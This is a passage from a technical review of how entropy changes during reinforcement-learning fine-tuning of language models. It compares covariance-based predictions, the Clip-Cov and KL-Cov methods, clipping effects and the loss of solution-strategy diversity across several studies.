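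Yu, Li and Wu (2026) report the closest fit in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*. They compared neighbouring checkpoints from eleven training runs, which covered six training methods and models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The covariance formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 cases. The fitted line between predicted and observed changes had a slope of 0.993, and the median error was 12.7%. They describe the calculation as an exact prediction over the full vocabulary from finite differences between checkpoints, so they apparently used measured logit changes. A policy whose logits had moved at random by similar amounts would pass the same test. Each run contributed only four transitions, so the result does show that the first-order formula stays accurate over long stretches of training.

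| Study | Source of the logit changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Predicted with the ordinary update, for whole responses | Similar curves |
| Jin and colleagues | Predicted with both updates, for tokens | Weak rank correlations |
| Zhang and colleagues | Predicted from sampled tokens | Close alignment |
| Yu and colleagues | Apparently measured | Right direction in 42 of 44 cases |

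The results of Jin and colleagues therefore don't conflict with those of Yu and colleagues. The covariance formula is accurate when the logit changes are known, but predicting those changes from advantages is much less reliable. Only Jin and colleagues tested the natural version directly, and it did poorly.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues used the natural formula to design two methods for keeping entropy up. They give each sampled token the score

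$$\big(\log\pi(y_i)-\overline{\log\pi}\big)\big(\hat A_i-\overline{\hat A}\big),$$

where the bars are averages over all tokens in the batch. At the first training step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score was 0.003, but the top 0.2% of tokens averaged 3.1. Those few tokens add 0.002 × 3.1 = 0.006 to the batch average, twice its total. The top half of all tokens adds 0.076 and the bottom half subtracts 0.073. The predicted change in entropy is thus a small difference between two large sums, so interfering with very few tokens can reverse it.

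Clip-Cov removes 0.02% of tokens from the update, chosen at random from those with scores between 1 and 5. KL-Cov leaves the highest-scoring tokens in the update but adds a KL penalty for changing their probabilities. It applies the penalty to 0.2% of tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for the 32-billion-parameter one. With KL-Cov, entropy stayed at more than ten times the level it settled at under GRPO. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

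| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

A standard entropy bonus did not help. Small bonuses had little effect, and a large one made entropy explode. An intermediate bonus kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy over the other settings.

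The score only approximates the theory's covariance, because it pools tokens from different prefixes. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so any token that follows a promising partial solution has a positive advantage on average. Suppose half the tokens follow prefixes with an entropy of 0.1 and an average estimated advantage of +0.4, and the other half follow prefixes with an entropy of 0.5 and an average estimated advantage of −0.4. Even if the choice of token made no difference to success, the pooled covariance would be 0.08, while the covariance within each prefix would be zero. Yu and colleagues found that failed responses have higher token entropy than successful ones, so this error probably occurs in practice. It may also have weakened the correlations in token-level tests.

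Later comparisons support the effect on entropy more clearly than the effect on accuracy. Jin and colleagues compared Clip-Cov with a control that removed the same proportion of tokens, chosen at random from those with positive advantages.

| Method | Entropy | Average accuracy | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Random removal | 0.058 | 44.9 | 73.1 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |

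These averages cover five mathematics benchmarks. Choosing tokens by their scores preserved more entropy than choosing at random, as the theory predicts, and raised pass@64, but did not improve average accuracy. In the runs by Yu and colleagues, Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy of six methods on a model with 3 billion parameters. On a model with 7 billion, KL-Cov had the highest, and accuracy in the Clip-Cov run collapsed until the model solved almost no problems. Yu and colleagues used one random seed per method, so these rankings may not be reliable.

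### Positive and negative advantages

Jin and colleagues also trained one model without negative-advantage tokens, which had an entropy of 0.015, and another without positive-advantage tokens, which had an entropy of 0.88. *EntroPIC* (2025) presents a proof that training on positive samples lowers entropy and training on negative samples raises it. Its method continually adjusts the two groups' weights to keep entropy near a target. However, the sign of the advantage cannot be the whole explanation, because rewarding a rare token raises entropy, as drawing A does in the example.

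Neither covariance formula predicts such a large difference. Suppose a prompt has only right and wrong responses, with advantages of $+a$ and $-b$. Training only on the right responses is equivalent to using a reward of $a$ for success and 0 for failure, while training only on the wrong ones is equivalent to using 0 and $-b$. Apart from scale, these rewards differ only by a constant, which acts as a baseline and does not affect the expected gradient, so with fresh samples both versions push the policy in the same direction on average.

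The difference must come from something the formulas leave out, such as sampling noise, clipping, the reuse of samples or the relative weight of different prompts. Sampling noise is a strong candidate because training only on correct responses is equivalent to using a low baseline, which made policies settle too early in the small tasks that Chung and colleagues studied.

Clipping also has a large effect on entropy. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28, with four updates per batch, entropy was 0.54 instead of 0.018. The upper limit mainly restrains rare tokens with positive advantages, whose probabilities would otherwise grow and spread out the distribution. Park and colleagues also found that clipping at the upper limit lowers entropy. The exact natural update has no clipping, so it cannot explain why such a small change in the limit makes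 so much difference.

### Entropy and the variety of correct answers

A fall in entropy can mean that a model makes fewer mistakes or that it knows fewer ways to be right. For right-or-wrong rewards, Yu and colleagues separate these possibilities. If a prompt's success rate is $\mu$, the entropy of its complete responses is exactly

$$H = h(\mu)+\mu H_{\text{right}}+(1-\mu)H_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $h(\mu)$ is the entropy of success against failure, and the other two terms contain the entropies among right and among wrong responses.

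If each response is one action, an exact natural step multiplies the probability of every right response by the same factor. It therefore leaves $H_{\text{right}}$ unchanged and can lower total entropy only by changing the success rate. An ordinary step, however, reduces variety among right responses. Suppose two right responses have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and the rest are wrong. Their ratio stays at 3 after a natural step but rises to 3.4 after an ordinary step of size 1.

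Yu and colleagues measured this variety by grouping valid solutions by strategy, and checked the classification against human labels. After training, the effective number of strategies was between 84% and 99.9% of its original value in every model they could assess. This loss is usually modest, but exact natural steps on whole responses would cause none. The natural policy gradient can thus reduce total entropy by removing wrong answers, but the loss of correct strategies must have another cause, such as the ordinary update's preference for common responses, incomplete sampling or shared weights.

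Models that kept more strategies generally had higher pass@64. The rank correlation was 0.81 across six methods used to train models with 3 billion parameters, which is suggestive but based on very few runs. Total entropy predicted accuracy poorly. One method reduced it to nearly zero early in training, but the 3-billion-parameter model still solved 61% of MATH500 problems and the 7-billion-parameter model solved 71%.

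### Proofs that assume the natural update

Some papers assume a tabular natural-gradient update in their proofs about language models. For example, *No Free Lunch* (2025) does so in studying training on a model's own confidence instead of an external reward. Some conclusions depend on this assumption more than others.

Suppose the reward for an action is its log-probability, so that the policy learns to be more confident. In a one-state task the advantage is $\log\pi(a)+H$, and the natural formula gives

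$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\log\pi\big).$$

A variance is never negative, so entropy falls unless all the actions are equally likely. In the three-action example, it falls by about 0.31 times the step size. A short ordinary gradient step lowers $H$ too, even with shared weights, because the average reward is $-H$. For the tabular natural update, we can also derive the exact rate and conclude that entropy falls for every prompt separately. With shared weights, a step could lower average entropy while raising it on some prompts.

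With external rewards, whether entropy rises or falls can depend on which update is assumed, as it did when B and C exchanged starting probabilities. A proof that entropy falls under the natural update therefore does not show that it falls under GRPO, because GRPO's expected first update on a single prompt follows the direction of the ordinary gradient. *Taming Extreme Tokens* bases its changes to GRPO on the natural formula, so the same uncertainty applies to them.
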